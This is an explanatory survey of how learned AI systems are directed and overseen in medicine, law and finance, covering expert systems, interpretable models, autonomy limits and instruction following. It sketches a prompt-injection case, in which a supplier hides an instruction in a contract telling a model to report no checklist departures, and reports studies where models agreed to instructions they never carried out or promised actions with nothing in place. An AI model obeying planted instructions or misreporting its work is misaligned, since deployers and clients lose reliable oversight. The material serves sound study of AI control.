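# Directing and Overseeing Learned AI Systems in Medicine, Law and Finance

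## How learned systems differ from written rules, and what professional oversight assumes

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from fitting numbers to data, not from rules a programmer wrote. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to flag suspicious scans and draft clinical notes, and law firms use them to search and summarise documents. The fitted numbers, called parameters or weights, determine the system's output for any input. A credit scorer may have a few dozen parameters, while the large language models behind today's chatbots and agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human input) have billions.

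Medicine, law and finance regulate the people and firms that work in them. A doctor, lawyer or lender owes duties to a patient, client or customer and answers for mistakes. Directing a learned system in these settings is a problem of controllability, which is how reliably someone outside the system can produce the behaviour they want and prevent what they do not want. An older kind of software, which unlike learned systems consisted of written rules, provides a standard of comparison.

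### A system made of written rules

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to help physicians identify the bacteria causing an infection and choose antibiotics. It was an expert system, in which specialists' knowledge was written as hundreds of if-then rules and kept separate from the general program that applied them. Each rule had a certainty factor, a number for how strongly its conditions supported its conclusion. During a consultation, a physician could type WHY to see the rule that led to a question the program had asked, or HOW to see the rules it had used to establish a fact.

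*Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) records a correction from start to finish. Davis had written TEIRESIAS, a program that let a medical expert repair MYCIN's rules without a programmer, and he played the expert in a case of bloodstream infection. MYCIN listed two likely organisms, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Davis rejected *Pseudomonas* and named two other bacteria that belonged on the list. TEIRESIAS then displayed the rule responsible, Rule 184. Under this rule, if an organism of unknown category was a gram-negative rod able to grow with or without oxygen, there was weak evidence (0.3) that it was *Pseudomonas*.

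Davis judged the rule sound but marked its first condition as one that should have failed, because the organism's category could be determined. It belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family that includes many gut bacteria. TEIRESIAS listed the two rules that might have reached that conclusion and the condition on which each had failed. Neither should have applied to this patient, so a rule was missing. Davis typed it in as Rule 383, and TEIRESIAS ran the case again. *Pseudomonas* was gone from the results, and the two missing bacteria now appeared because another rule that depended on the category could apply. The program stored Rule 383 with its author, date and rationale, and the patient who had prompted it.

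Davis had deleted an existing rule to create the fault, so the session shows how such a repair is made but not how often such repairs succeed. The same procedure would also have exposed a wrong rule, because at each step the expert had to approve the rule on the screen or correct it.

Written rules did not make MYCIN fully predictable. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984), reports that nobody could guarantee the rules were correct and complete. The rules overlapped, so the same evidence could count twice, and some experts would set a new rule's certainty factor only after looking at related rules. Davis reran the whole consultation because it was seldom possible to calculate how one new rule would affect a case. MYCIN performed well in studies of its decisions, but the team never tested it on hospital wards as they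 had intended. Still, a physician could read a rule, judge it as a medical statement and change it, knowing that the change would affect only patients who met the rule's conditions.

### How training produces behaviour

A learned system has no such unit. Suppose a bank holds records of 50,000 past loans, each with some facts about the borrower and a note of whether the borrower repaid. The developer, meaning the organisation that trains the model, first chooses a form for it. The simplest is a weighted sum, in which the score equals *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* for two facts *a* and *b*. The weights start at arbitrary values. A training program then computes the model's predictions for a batch of records and compares them with what happened. It condenses the errors into one number, the loss, for example the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. Calculus gives the slope of the loss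 with respect to every weight, and the program moves all the weights a small step downhill at the same time:

*w*ᵢ ← *w*ᵢ − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*ᵢ

Here *L* is the loss and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this step, often many thousands of times, until the loss stops falling on records the developer held back for checking.

Developers train language models with the same procedure on a far larger scale. The examples are passages of text, the prediction is a probability for each possible next word or fragment, and the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word or fragment that came next. The loss is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.11 when *p* is 0.9. Developers then usually train the model further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

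The developer chooses the data, the form of the model and the loss, but training sets the weights. They are a compromise among all the examples, and no example has a weight of its own. The loss measures only agreement with the record. If the record consists of past doctors' diagnoses, training rewards the model for matching them, including the mistaken ones.

### What happens when one case is corrected

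Suppose a bank's scorer approves an applicant when 2*a* + *b* is at least 10. Applicant A, with *a* = 3 and *b* = 3, scores 9 and is declined, but would have repaid. Raising the weight on *a* from 2 to 2.4 corrects this error by raising A's score to 10.2. But it also raises the score of applicant B, with *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, from 9 to 10.6, so the bank now approves a loan that B will not repay.

With two weights, it is easy to look for a better repair. Raising the weight on *b* to 1.4 and leaving the weight on *a* unchanged approves A and still declines B, but it approves another applicant, C, with *a* = 2 and *b* = 5, whom the bank was also right to decline.

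| Applicant (*a*, *b*) | Right decision | 2*a* + *b* | 2.4*a* + *b* | 2*a* + 1.4*b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (3, 3) | approve | 9 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| B (4, 1) | decline | 9 | 10.6 | 9.4 |
| C (2, 5) | decline | 9 | 9.8 | 11 |

No other pair of weights works, and moving the threshold doesn't help either, because A lies exactly halfway between B and C. Any weighted sum gives A the average of their scores, so if B and C both fall short of the threshold, A must too. The developer has to change the form of the model, for instance by adding a third weight on the product of *a* and *b*. That can separate the three applicants, but the new weight also affects everyone else's score. Larger models can fit awkward cases that smaller ones cannot, but they have more weights whose side effects someone has to check.

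A computer can quickly calculate a network's exact output for any single input, even if the network has billions of parameters. It is harder to predict how changing those parameters will affect the network's response to inputs nobody has tried. One parameter can contribute to a vast number of outputs. Because the layers feed into one another, the effect of changing one parameter depends on the values of the others, and doubling the change may not double the effect. A developer who retrains an image classifier to stop it misreading one kind of scan can test it on every scan on file, but not on the scans of next year's patients.

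Two older findings show side effects of this sort in real networks. Wheeler's *Autonomy*, a handbook chapter on machines to which people hand over control, describes networks that learned Atari video games one after another and lost their skill at the earlier games, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Current models handle many tasks at once, so this is no longer a limit on what networks can do, but it shows that later training can overwrite earlier behaviour. In the other finding, a network that sorted pictures into cars and everything else misclassified pictures of cars after researchers changed a few pixels, too slightly for a person to notice. A developer can add the altered pictures to the training data, but Wheeler compares this to flattening a lump under a carpet, which comes up again somewhere else. The concern is that fixing one error may create another, though Wheeler doesn't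 measure how often this happens.

### Three sources of opacity

People often call learned systems black boxes, a term that covers several different obstacles to understanding them. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three. The first is secrecy, when a company withholds its model or data to protect its business or to stop people gaming the system. The second is a lack of technical literacy, since most of the people a system affects cannot read code or statistics. The third is the nature of the model. A large network combines so many quantities, in ways so unlike human reasoning, that even an expert with full access cannot follow how it reached a result.

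A regulator can overcome secrecy by compelling disclosure, and a hospital can make up for a lack of expertise by hiring someone who understands statistics, but neither step makes a billion weights readable. The two-weight scorer has almost no opacity of this last kind, because anyone who knows what *a* and *b* stand for can see how much each one counts. MYCIN had little of it either, but its rules could still puzzle a reader. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that students learned poorly from the rules because each one compressed several steps of medical reasoning and left out the intermediate ones.

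Black and Murray (2019), in *Regulating AI and Machine Learning*, note that an operator can set out the reasoning of a decision tree, a chain of simple tests that ends in a result, before anyone uses the system, but cannot do this for a neural network. A law that demanded reasoning in advance would therefore amount to a ban on neural networks, even for tasks where they give better results. Regulators can still have a network tested for reliability, and they can examine its training data and how its developer built it. Researchers have also devised methods for explaining outputs afterwards, with mixed success.

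### Where people can intervene, and who they are

People can change how a learned system behaves by acting on its inputs and instructions, its parameters or its outputs. A bank might refuse to score applicants whose records are incomplete or, if it uses a language model, write instructions that accompany every request. It might change the model's weights through further training. Or it might leave the model unchanged and send every score between 9 and 11 to a loan officer, who would then see all three of the applicants above.

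Different parties control these options. The developer controls the parameters. The deployer is the hospital, firm or bank that uses the system, and it decides which cases and instructions the system receives and what happens to the results. The professional is the licensed person who acts on an output and owes duties to the patient, client or customer.

One person or organisation can hold more than one role. A bank that trains its own credit scorer is both developer and deployer, and a lawyer in sole practice who subscribes to a drafting tool is both deployer and professional. Many current products also involve another company. For example, a vendor may build a note-writing tool on another firm's foundation model (a large general model) and sell the tool to a hospital. If the vendor fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a smaller set of examples), it also becomes a developer of sorts.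 The physician who signs the note usually has no access to the model's parameters and may not know which company trained them.

### Control and oversight

Policy documents call for "human oversight" and "human control" of AI interchangeably. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reviews how management and AI research use both terms and proposes separating them by time and level. Control acts before or during operation, through technical means or working arrangements, while oversight takes place at the level of policy and governance, or after the fact. A dose limit on an infusion pump is control in this sense, and so is training a language model to refuse certain requests, because the training happens before the model produces any output. Oversight includes appeals, audits of past decisions and liability for harm. The paper also counts red-teaming (trying to provoke failures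 before release) as oversight, because finding a fault does not remove it.

Some arrangements fit either description. A doctor who reads a drafted note before signing it could be part of the system that produces notes or an outside check on it. The original example is a factory line with a quality inspector, where management chooses the description but must state what the inspection is for and how it achieves that purpose.

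Oversight prevents harm only where the overseer has some means of control. Review after the fact may be enough for a bank, which can reverse a fraudulent payment if it discovers it in time, but a hospital cannot take back a drug that a patient has already received. Control requires someone either to define in advance what the system may do or to judge each case as it happens. Under classical control theory, the controller also needs a known system and enough feedback from it. A drug pump limited to a set dose range meets these conditions easily, but a language model that answers open-ended clinical questions does not.

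All oversight depends on detecting failures. Manheim and Homewood suggest measuring it roughly by multiplying three rates: the share of activity that the oversight covers, the share of failures it detects there, and the share of detected failures that someone remedies. If a hospital's doctors review half of all drafted notes, notice 60% of the errors in those notes, and correct 90% of the errors they notice, they remove 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 27% of all errors. Nearly three quarters of the errors stay in the record, even if a doctor is formally responsible for every draft. Manheim and Homewood therefore put the burden on developers and deployers to show that their methods are adequate to the risk. Having a human in the loop is not enough to show this, and they think no adequate method exists for some uses.

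### What professional regulation assumes

The rules of medicine, law and finance differ by country and field, but they share some assumptions about how professional work gets done. Most of these rules are older than learned systems.

Professional oversight assumes that a particular person is responsible. A physician signs the prescription. A lawyer who signs a filing in a United States federal court certifies that it rests on a reasonable inquiry, and British financial rules make named senior managers accountable for defined parts of a firm's business. With a learned system, the person who signs could seldom have changed the behaviour that went wrong, and the organisation that could have changed it is outside the profession. Black and Murray point out that AI developers have no long-standing norms of conduct, no settled methods for turning principles into practice and no licensing body.

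Professional oversight also assumes a standard of care against which a court or professional body can judge someone's conduct. English courts, for example, have long asked whether a responsible body of medical opinion would have accepted what a doctor did. That test works because other doctors know what the task involves. It is harder to apply to a doctor's decision to rely on a particular model for a particular patient, because the profession may have little shared experience of such decisions and the model may have changed since it was last studied.

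Professionals must be able to give reasons. United States law entitles a rejected loan applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal. MYCIN's builders made explanation a design requirement because they believed physicians would not consult a program whose expertise they could not examine. *Major Lessons from This Work* also mentions legal guidelines against prescribing a drug without understanding why it is appropriate. A physician using MYCIN could at least read the rule it had applied, whereas one using a neural network gets an output, perhaps with an explanation from a separate method or the model itself. The physician then has to decide how far to believe that explanation.

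Finally, the rules assume that people can correct errors, both for the person harmed and for those who come after. With a learned system, a lender can still reverse a refusal and a doctor can still amend a note, but preventing the same error in later cases is harder. When Davis added Rule 383, the correction applied from then on to every patient who met its conditions. Correcting a drafted note, by contrast, does not change the model's parameters, so the next patient with a similar history may get the same mistake unless the doctor reports it and someone with access to the model or its instructions acts on the report.

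## Choosing the kind of model and limiting what it may do

A deployer has to choose what kind of system to use before it can instruct or test one. It can write rules, as MYCIN's builders did. It can train a model simple enough for its staff to read, or an opaque one whose behaviour they can only observe. It can also leave the work to people.

Written rules suit a task whose criterion someone can already state, such as a maximum dose or a minimum age for a loan. A readable model suits a task where staff know which facts matter but not how much each should count. The simplest is a scorecard, which gives points for each fact and adds them up. A generalised additive model (GAM) is more flexible. It has the form

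*f*(*x*) = *g*₁(*x*₁) + *g*₂(*x*₂) + … + *g*ₖ(*x*ₖ)

where training fits a separate curve *g* to each fact *x*. A lender can plot the curve for income and see at once if the model penalises people for earning more. An explainable boosting machine is a kind of GAM that usually adds a few terms for pairs of facts. Opaque models include neural networks and ensembles, which combine the outputs of hundreds of decision trees.

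Sometimes the right choice is not to use a learned system. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a large bank that built a learned model for its trading business, found that it did not consistently beat the existing model, and kept the old one.

### Rudin's case for readable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models. An interpretable model has a restricted form, such as a short list of rules, that is useful to people in the field or consistent with what they know about it. Rudin does not accept a separate explanation of a black box as a substitute, because an explanation that matched the model in every case would make the model unnecessary.

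Rudin argues that a more complicated model is not necessarily more accurate, particularly when the data are meaningful facts in a table. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team made larger gains by studying its models and then finding and correcting faults in the data, which a comparison of algorithms on a fixed dataset leaves out.

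Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It requires more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) contain at least one error. The score also doesn't account for the seriousness of the current charge, which judges have to weigh separately, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. On data from Broward County, Florida, a learned list of three rules about age, sex and past offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS.

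An algorithm found that list by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus λ times the number of rules. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best such list is computationally hard, and many organisations have nobody trained to build one. Rudin thinks the effort is worthwhile because a flawed model costs more than an analyst's time.

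Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. Rudin had not yet encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, but acknowledged that some might exist.

### London's case for tested results

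In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued the opposing case in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is sure how lithium steadies mood. Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong. London concludes that careful testing gives better grounds for trust than an explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", because a hospital that turns down a more accurate system when nobody can explain how it works will miss diseases it could have found.

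London also disputes the lesson others draw from a well-known case. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than average, because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, where the extra care kept more of them alive. The researchers therefore preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and change the effect of asthma. London replies that the network was right about who died under ordinary practice. It would have been wrong only if used to decide who needed care most, and correcting the asthma term would not make it suitable for that, because every other patient's outcome also reflects their treatment.

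This is a fair point about what the data can support. But someone had to notice the asthma effect before anyone could ask what the model was predicting, and such effects are much easier to notice in a readable model.

In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply to London that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, which gives designers a reason to build interpretable ones. Patients don't benefit from a system their doctors ignore, but the doctors' preference doesn't show that an interpretable system would lead to better care.

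Much of the dispute between Rudin and London depends on how accurate a readable model is compared with the opaque one, which people can measure. Rudin's rule applies only when the readable model is as accurate, and London's objection has force only when it is less accurate.

### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Most comparisons use the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. It equals the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen person who had the outcome than for one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

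On clinical data in tables, explainable models can score almost as well as opaque ones. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained ten models on a US health survey of 442,067 people to identify those who had ever had a heart attack. The explainable boosting machine scored 0.843 and the best opaque model 0.844. When the researchers removed two facts that may follow from a heart attack, a heart disease diagnosis and a chest scan, every model's score fell by about 0.05, roughly fifty times the gap between those two models.

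In the same study, Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested whether readability helps in fixing a model. With a single threshold for both sexes, the readable model found 89.0% of men's past heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. The researchers could see that sex affected the predictions through its combinations with age, general health and smoking. They cut the average gap from 12.8 percentage points to 1.0 by editing those terms and giving each sex its own baseline. But separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well, and they also worked on an opaque model, so reducing the disparity did not require a readable one.

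The gap is larger in credit data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan records. Logistic regression, the weighted sum behind many scorecards, averaged 0.715. CatBoost, a tree ensemble, averaged 0.750, and TabPFN-3, a foundation model for tables, averaged 0.764. The difference is similar to the three to five points that a much-cited 2015 benchmark found for ensembles, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026). The gap probably overstates how much performance is lost by choosing a readable model, because none of the 33 methods was a GAM and a plain weighted sum can only fit straight-line relationships.

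A model that ranks applicants better can still give less accurate probabilities. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was almost exactly right overall. A bank can use TabPFN-3's predictions uncorrected if it only ranks applicants, but it has to correct them before using them to set interest rates or reserves.

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found neither kind of model consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better with more records and more facts per record, though this advantage shrank over time. Small clinical studies can't establish which kind is better for a particular hospital. In *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery*, which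 covered 78 patients, logistic regression scored 0.881 and the best ensemble 0.885, but the sample was too small to reliably detect a difference below about 0.031. A deployer therefore has to fit both kinds of model to its own records and compare them.

It also has to check that a model meant to be readable is readable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, notes that the terms for pairs of inputs in such models often have contours too irregular for a practitioner to interpret or to check against what the field knows. Koike replaces them with simple bell-shaped surfaces and gets accuracy comparable to standard generalized additive models (GAMs). Lenders can also combine opaque and readable models. In *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), an opaque model only picks out the most useful facts, and a readable model built on those facts makes the predictions.

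### Tasks with no readable substitute

All these comparisons involve a fixed list of facts as the input and a single number as the output. In drafting, the input can be any document and the output is prose. A language model that chooses each of 200 word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000 can produce about 10⁹⁴⁰ different passages, and no scorecard assigns points to passages of prose. A template with blanks is a readable way to produce a standard letter, but it fails when the letter has to answer something unexpected.

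Open-ended diagnosis has the same difficulty. MYCIN's rules covered a few kinds of infection, and the program prompted users for the facts it needed. A system that accepts any complaint in the patient's own words has no fixed list of questions or complete list of answers. A hospital can make part of the process readable by having a language model extract facts from the notes and passing them to a scorecard. Staff can then check the scorecard's arithmetic, but the model that extracts the facts is still opaque and can make errors.

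### Limits that take the place of direction

A deployer that can't direct an opaque model's reasoning can still restrict what the model affects. These restrictions are written rules outside the model, so a hospital, for example, can read them and change one without disturbing the others.

The most basic limit is a list of permitted tasks. London's argument requires such a list, because if testing justifies trust in a tool, that trust extends only to the tested uses, much as a drug's approval covers named conditions. Successful tests on adults' chest X-rays, for example, do not justify trusting a tool to read children's.

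The deployer also decides how much the system may do by itself. Published scales of autonomy differ, but five levels cover most professional uses.

| Level | What the system does | What a person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | finds or displays facts | draws the conclusion | a search tool lists relevant judgments |
| Suggestion | proposes a conclusion or text | accepts, changes or rejects it | a tool drafts a clinical note |
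| Action after approval | prepares an action and waits | approves each action | an agent queues a payment for release |
| Supervised action | acts at once | watches and can step in | a fraud system freezes cards while an analyst is on duty |
| Unsupervised action | acts at once | reviews the results later | a trading program places orders in milliseconds |

Caps limit the money or the clinical severity at stake in one decision, but they have to cover totals as well. If a lender lets a model approve loans of up to $2,000 and it approves 5,000 in a day, the same mistake may affect up to $10 million in loans.

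Mandatory hand-over sends certain cases to a person. It works best when a separate program can check the trigger, such as a missing blood pressure reading or a sum above the cap. A rule that the model must hand over emergencies is much weaker if the model itself has to recognise them, because any emergency it misses will not be handed over.

Finally, a named person must have the authority to stop the system and a method that works even if the model doesn't follow a typed instruction to stop. For an agent, that method is to withdraw its access rights. The deployer also needs another way to do the work. For example, a clinic can't in practice switch off the system that sorts its patients if no one there can still sort them by hand.

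### When nobody can intervene in time

*Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, describes three levels of user control over a medical device. Under direct control, the device performs a task and waits for the user to act before it continues. Under supervisory control, it senses, decides and acts by itself, but the user watches and can intervene. With no control, the user can't intervene in time. One device may have different levels of control for different functions.

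A stop button doesn't give a surgeon control over a robot's movement if the robot can cause injury a fifth of a second after an error and the surgeon needs a full second to react. RAPS argues that this can still be the safer design, because during eye surgery a person may know too little about the state of the robot, and decide too slowly, to improve on what it does. Supervision then consists of continuous oversight and periodic reviews of results, for single patients and for groups. Any limit on where or how deep the robot may cut must be set before the operation starts.

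### One allocation for each profession

An emergency department might want a triage tool to rank waiting patients. The inputs are mostly facts in a table, such as age, pulse and main complaint, so a readable score is a reasonable first choice. Written rules override the score and send anyone with, for example, chest pain and low blood pressure straight to a doctor. The tool may move a patient up the queue without approval, but only a nurse may move one down, and the tool may never send anyone home. It must hand a case over to staff if a vital sign is missing or the patient belongs to a group absent from the test data. If the tool goes wrong, the nurse in charge returns to manual triage.

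Choosing the readable score would be wrong if an opaque model, run silently beside it for some months, ranked more of the true emergencies near the top. Some patients would then be treated later because the hospital had put readability first, as London warns. In ordinary use, the warning sign is a patient the tool ranked low who needed intensive care within a day.

A law firm that wants to review suppliers' contracts has to use an opaque language model, because the same obligation can be worded in so many ways. The firm can limit the model to contracts under one country's law and to two tasks: flagging departures from a checklist and suggesting new wording. A lawyer approves every change, and the tool has no way to send anything to the other side. For contracts worth more than $250,000, a lawyer reads the whole document. Unreadable scans and contracts under unfamiliar law also go to a lawyer,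 and the firm can cut off the tool's access to the firm's files at any time.

The dangerous failure here is a missed clause, which may go unnoticed until a dispute years later. To find these sooner, lawyers have to read a random sample of the contracts in which the tool flagged nothing. The firm may also discover that it chose a more powerful system than it needed. If nearly all its contracts follow a few standard forms, an ordinary comparison program will find every changed word.

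A bank can estimate how much money it would save by using an opaque lending model that is more accurate than a readable one. Suppose it takes 10,000 past loans and sets both models to approve 8,000 of them. The readable model approves 400 borrowers who defaulted, and the opaque model approves 360. At an average loss of $3,000 per default, the opaque model saves $120,000. A small lender could easily spend more than that on the extra testing and on producing the specific reasons that US law requires for a refusal. A lender with a hundred times as many applications would save $12 million and might choose the opaque model.

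Suppose the bank is small and chooses the readable model. It lets the model approve loans of up to $10,000 when the score is well clear of the threshold, with a daily limit on the total. Loan officers decide borderline cases, larger loans and every refusal, and the bank keeps the previous scorecard ready as a replacement. If the model approves too many bad risks, defaults will rise above its predictions, though this may take a year to show. The bank's records can't show whether it is refusing good applicants, because nobody sees whether a person who received no loan would have repaid it. The bank can find out only by lending to a small random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse.

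## Directing a system through instructions and filters

Most hospitals, law firms and banks rent their language models from another company and cannot change the parameters. They direct a model through the text they give it and the checks they apply to its output. A deployer that runs its own copy can also adjust the numbers the model computes between input and output. A credit-scoring model or image classifier takes no instructions in words, but its deployer can still set written rules for its use.

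### An instruction is one more input

Suppose a clinic uses a language model to draft discharge letters and wants it to state only doses that appear in the patient's record. The clinic writes this instruction once, and its software adds it to every request. Developers call such standing instructions a system prompt. The doctor's request, called the user prompt, comes after it. The software may also add retrieved documents, such as pages of the record that a search program has found. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments.

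A conventional program can block any dose missing from the record with a line of code that runs every time. When a language model drafting a medical letter is instructed to leave out such doses, the instruction only changes the probabilities the model computes for each possible next token, as the rest of the text does. If the record gives no dose but most similar letters say "40 mg" at a certain point, the model might give "40" a probability of 0.6 without the instruction and 0.01 with it. The invented dose would then still appear in about one letter in a hundred.

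Earlier words influence later ones through a mechanism called attention. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, write its output at position *t* as a weighted sum over the text so far:

*y*ₜ = *a*ₜ₁*v*₁ + *a*ₜ₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₜₜ*v*ₜ

Each *v* is the information one token contributes, and each *a* is how much position *t* draws from that token. In the most common form of attention, the *a* values add up to one, so an instruction shares that total with everything else in the text, including a long patient history. The model computes the *a* values from the text and its trained weights, and repeats the process through many layers. Developers train models to favour the system prompt over the user prompt when the two conflict, but this priority is also learned behaviour.

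Others besides the clinic also write standing instructions. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a stack with the model provider's rules at the top, the deployer's below and the user's preferences at the bottom. The people who write one layer often cannot see the others, and providers can change theirs at short notice. Among the 287 papers it reviews, some report that ranking instructions keeps behaviour consistent, while others report that models followed a lower-ranked instruction more reliably than a higher-ranked one.

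Neumann and her co-authors warn that regulators who rely on the text of instructions may get a "false sense of control". A US executive order of July 2025, for example, lets companies that sell language models to the government show political neutrality by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. An inspector who has read the prompt still has to run the model to find out whether it does what the prompt's author wanted.

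Retrieved documents can supply facts that the model never saw in training, and a reader can check the answer against them, but they don't guarantee that the answer will match what they say. Amo Alonso and Pavone cite a 2024 study in which leading legal AI tools gave false or unsupported answers to 17–33% of queries, although some vendors had advertised their products as free of such errors. A broader assessment found rates of 58–88% for general-purpose models on legal questions. These figures are two years old, and current tools may do much better.

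An attacker can also plant instructions for the model in a retrieved document, which is called prompt injection. For example, a supplier could hide a sentence in a contract telling the model to report no departures from the law firm's checklist. The firm regards the contract as material to examine, but the model receives it in the same sequence as the firm's instructions and can rely only on its training to tell them apart.

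### How many instructions a model follows

Professional products often have long lists of standing instructions, and small failure rates add up. Suppose a model follows each of twenty instructions in 99% of outputs, and that its failures are independent, so breaking one instruction doesn't change the chance of breaking another. It then follows all twenty in about 82% of outputs (0.99²⁰). To follow all twenty in 99% of outputs, it would have to follow each one in about 99.95%.

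The result changes if failures are correlated. If a system follows each of twenty instructions 99% of the time, 1,000 letters will contain 200 failures on average, but those failures can be spread across many letters or concentrated in a few.

| How failures fall | Letters with a failure | Failures in each of those letters | Letters that follow all twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never two in one letter | 200 | 1 | 80% |
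| Independently | about 182 | usually 1 | about 82% |
| Always together | 10 | 20 | 99% |

If failures always occur together, far more letters are perfect, but the ten bad ones break every instruction and are harder to find. A clinic that reads 30 random letters has about a 74% chance of missing all ten, whereas with independent failures it would almost certainly see at least one faulty letter. Real failures probably fall between these two cases, because an unusually long record or an odd request can make several instructions fail at once.

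The calculation also assumes the rate stays at 99% as the list grows. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports a test of this assumption on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each instruction told the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so a program could check every replacement. Over 2,958 requests and 642,430 trials, the model could be given about 37 or 38 instructions and still make 95% of the replacements correctly. When the text was as dense as possible with words to replace, the number fell to 18 or 19.

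A follow-up on seven models, *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026), found that all of them made more errors later in the answer and on rules further down the list. It estimated that GPT-4o mini gets only half its word replacements right with 36.4 rules, while the earlier test had it getting 95% right with close to that number. The exact capacity depends heavily on the set-up, so a deployer can't use it as a specification. The pattern across models is more useful, and it supports keeping lists and outputs short and putting the most important instructions first. Swapping words is also easier to define than most professional instructions, such as mentioning any allergy that matters for a new drug.

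Models can also agree to an instruction and then not carry it out. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gave six models an instruction about how to work through a set of 50 files. In the 60 sessions with the default wording, the models accepted the instruction at least 90% of the time but never carried it out. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, agreed in all ten of its sessions. A law firm that tells an agent to read every contract in full should check the log of files the agent opened, because the agent's statement that it read them is weak evidence.

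Newer models do better on a related test. *Empty Commitments* (2026) gave models requests such as reminders and later follow-ups, and counted how often they promised to act with nothing in place to fulfil the promise. Open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters made such promises in 45.9% of responses. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%, or 1.7% when the prompt described the environment it was running in, and never falsely claimed to have acted in 5,860 responses. GPT-6.1 Sol graded its own replies and ran at a different randomness setting from the other models, so the exact rates are uncertain, but these differences are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

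Such progress matters a great deal. If a model follows each of the twenty instructions 99.9% of the time, then, again assuming independence, 98% of its outputs follow all of them. But a hospital that sends 1,000 letters a day would still send about 20 that break an instruction, and it could not identify those letters from the instructions alone.

### Sensitivity to wording

Two questions that mean the same thing to a doctor can still be different inputs to a model, and nothing in the model forces its answers to match. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 6,614 pairs of medical questions. One question in a pair might ask whether a treatment is safe and the other whether it is dangerous. Both questions came with the same clinical trial abstracts, and a separate model judged whether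 the two answers reached the same conclusion.

Answers to differently framed versions of a question agreed in 72.0% of cases, compared with 76.2% when the researchers asked the same positively worded question twice. Changing the framing therefore added about four percentage points of disagreement to the 24% that occurred with identical wording. The effect grew when the user kept pressing one view over several turns, but it was no stronger in plain language than in technical language.

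Identical questions can get different answers, partly because the software usually picks each token at random in proportion to its probability. A deployer can remove most of this variation by having the software always take the most probable token, but a repeatable answer can still be wrong. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), which tested small models on clinical questions, Gemma 2 gave the most consistent answers across different wordings but was also the least accurate, with 33.0–43.5% correct.

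Models that read medical images have the same weakness. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) tested several models on the same cases, using four equivalent prompts written in different styles of clinical documentation. The predictions varied substantially, and for the weaker models they varied more when the prompt included a long patient history. Two hospitals with different note-taking styles could therefore get different results from the same model on similar patients.

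When a judge consults a chatbot, the wording of the question could affect how the case is decided. The US judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance covered an accident on an in-ground trampoline. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) put 138 insurance scenarios to 15 models in nine forms. Some forms reversed "yes or no" or asked whether the person was *not* covered. Small changes of form often changed the conclusion, so a lawyer could try several wordings and show the court only the one that helped the client. The models' judgments were also at best moderately correlated with those of 1,338 people who had answered similar questions.

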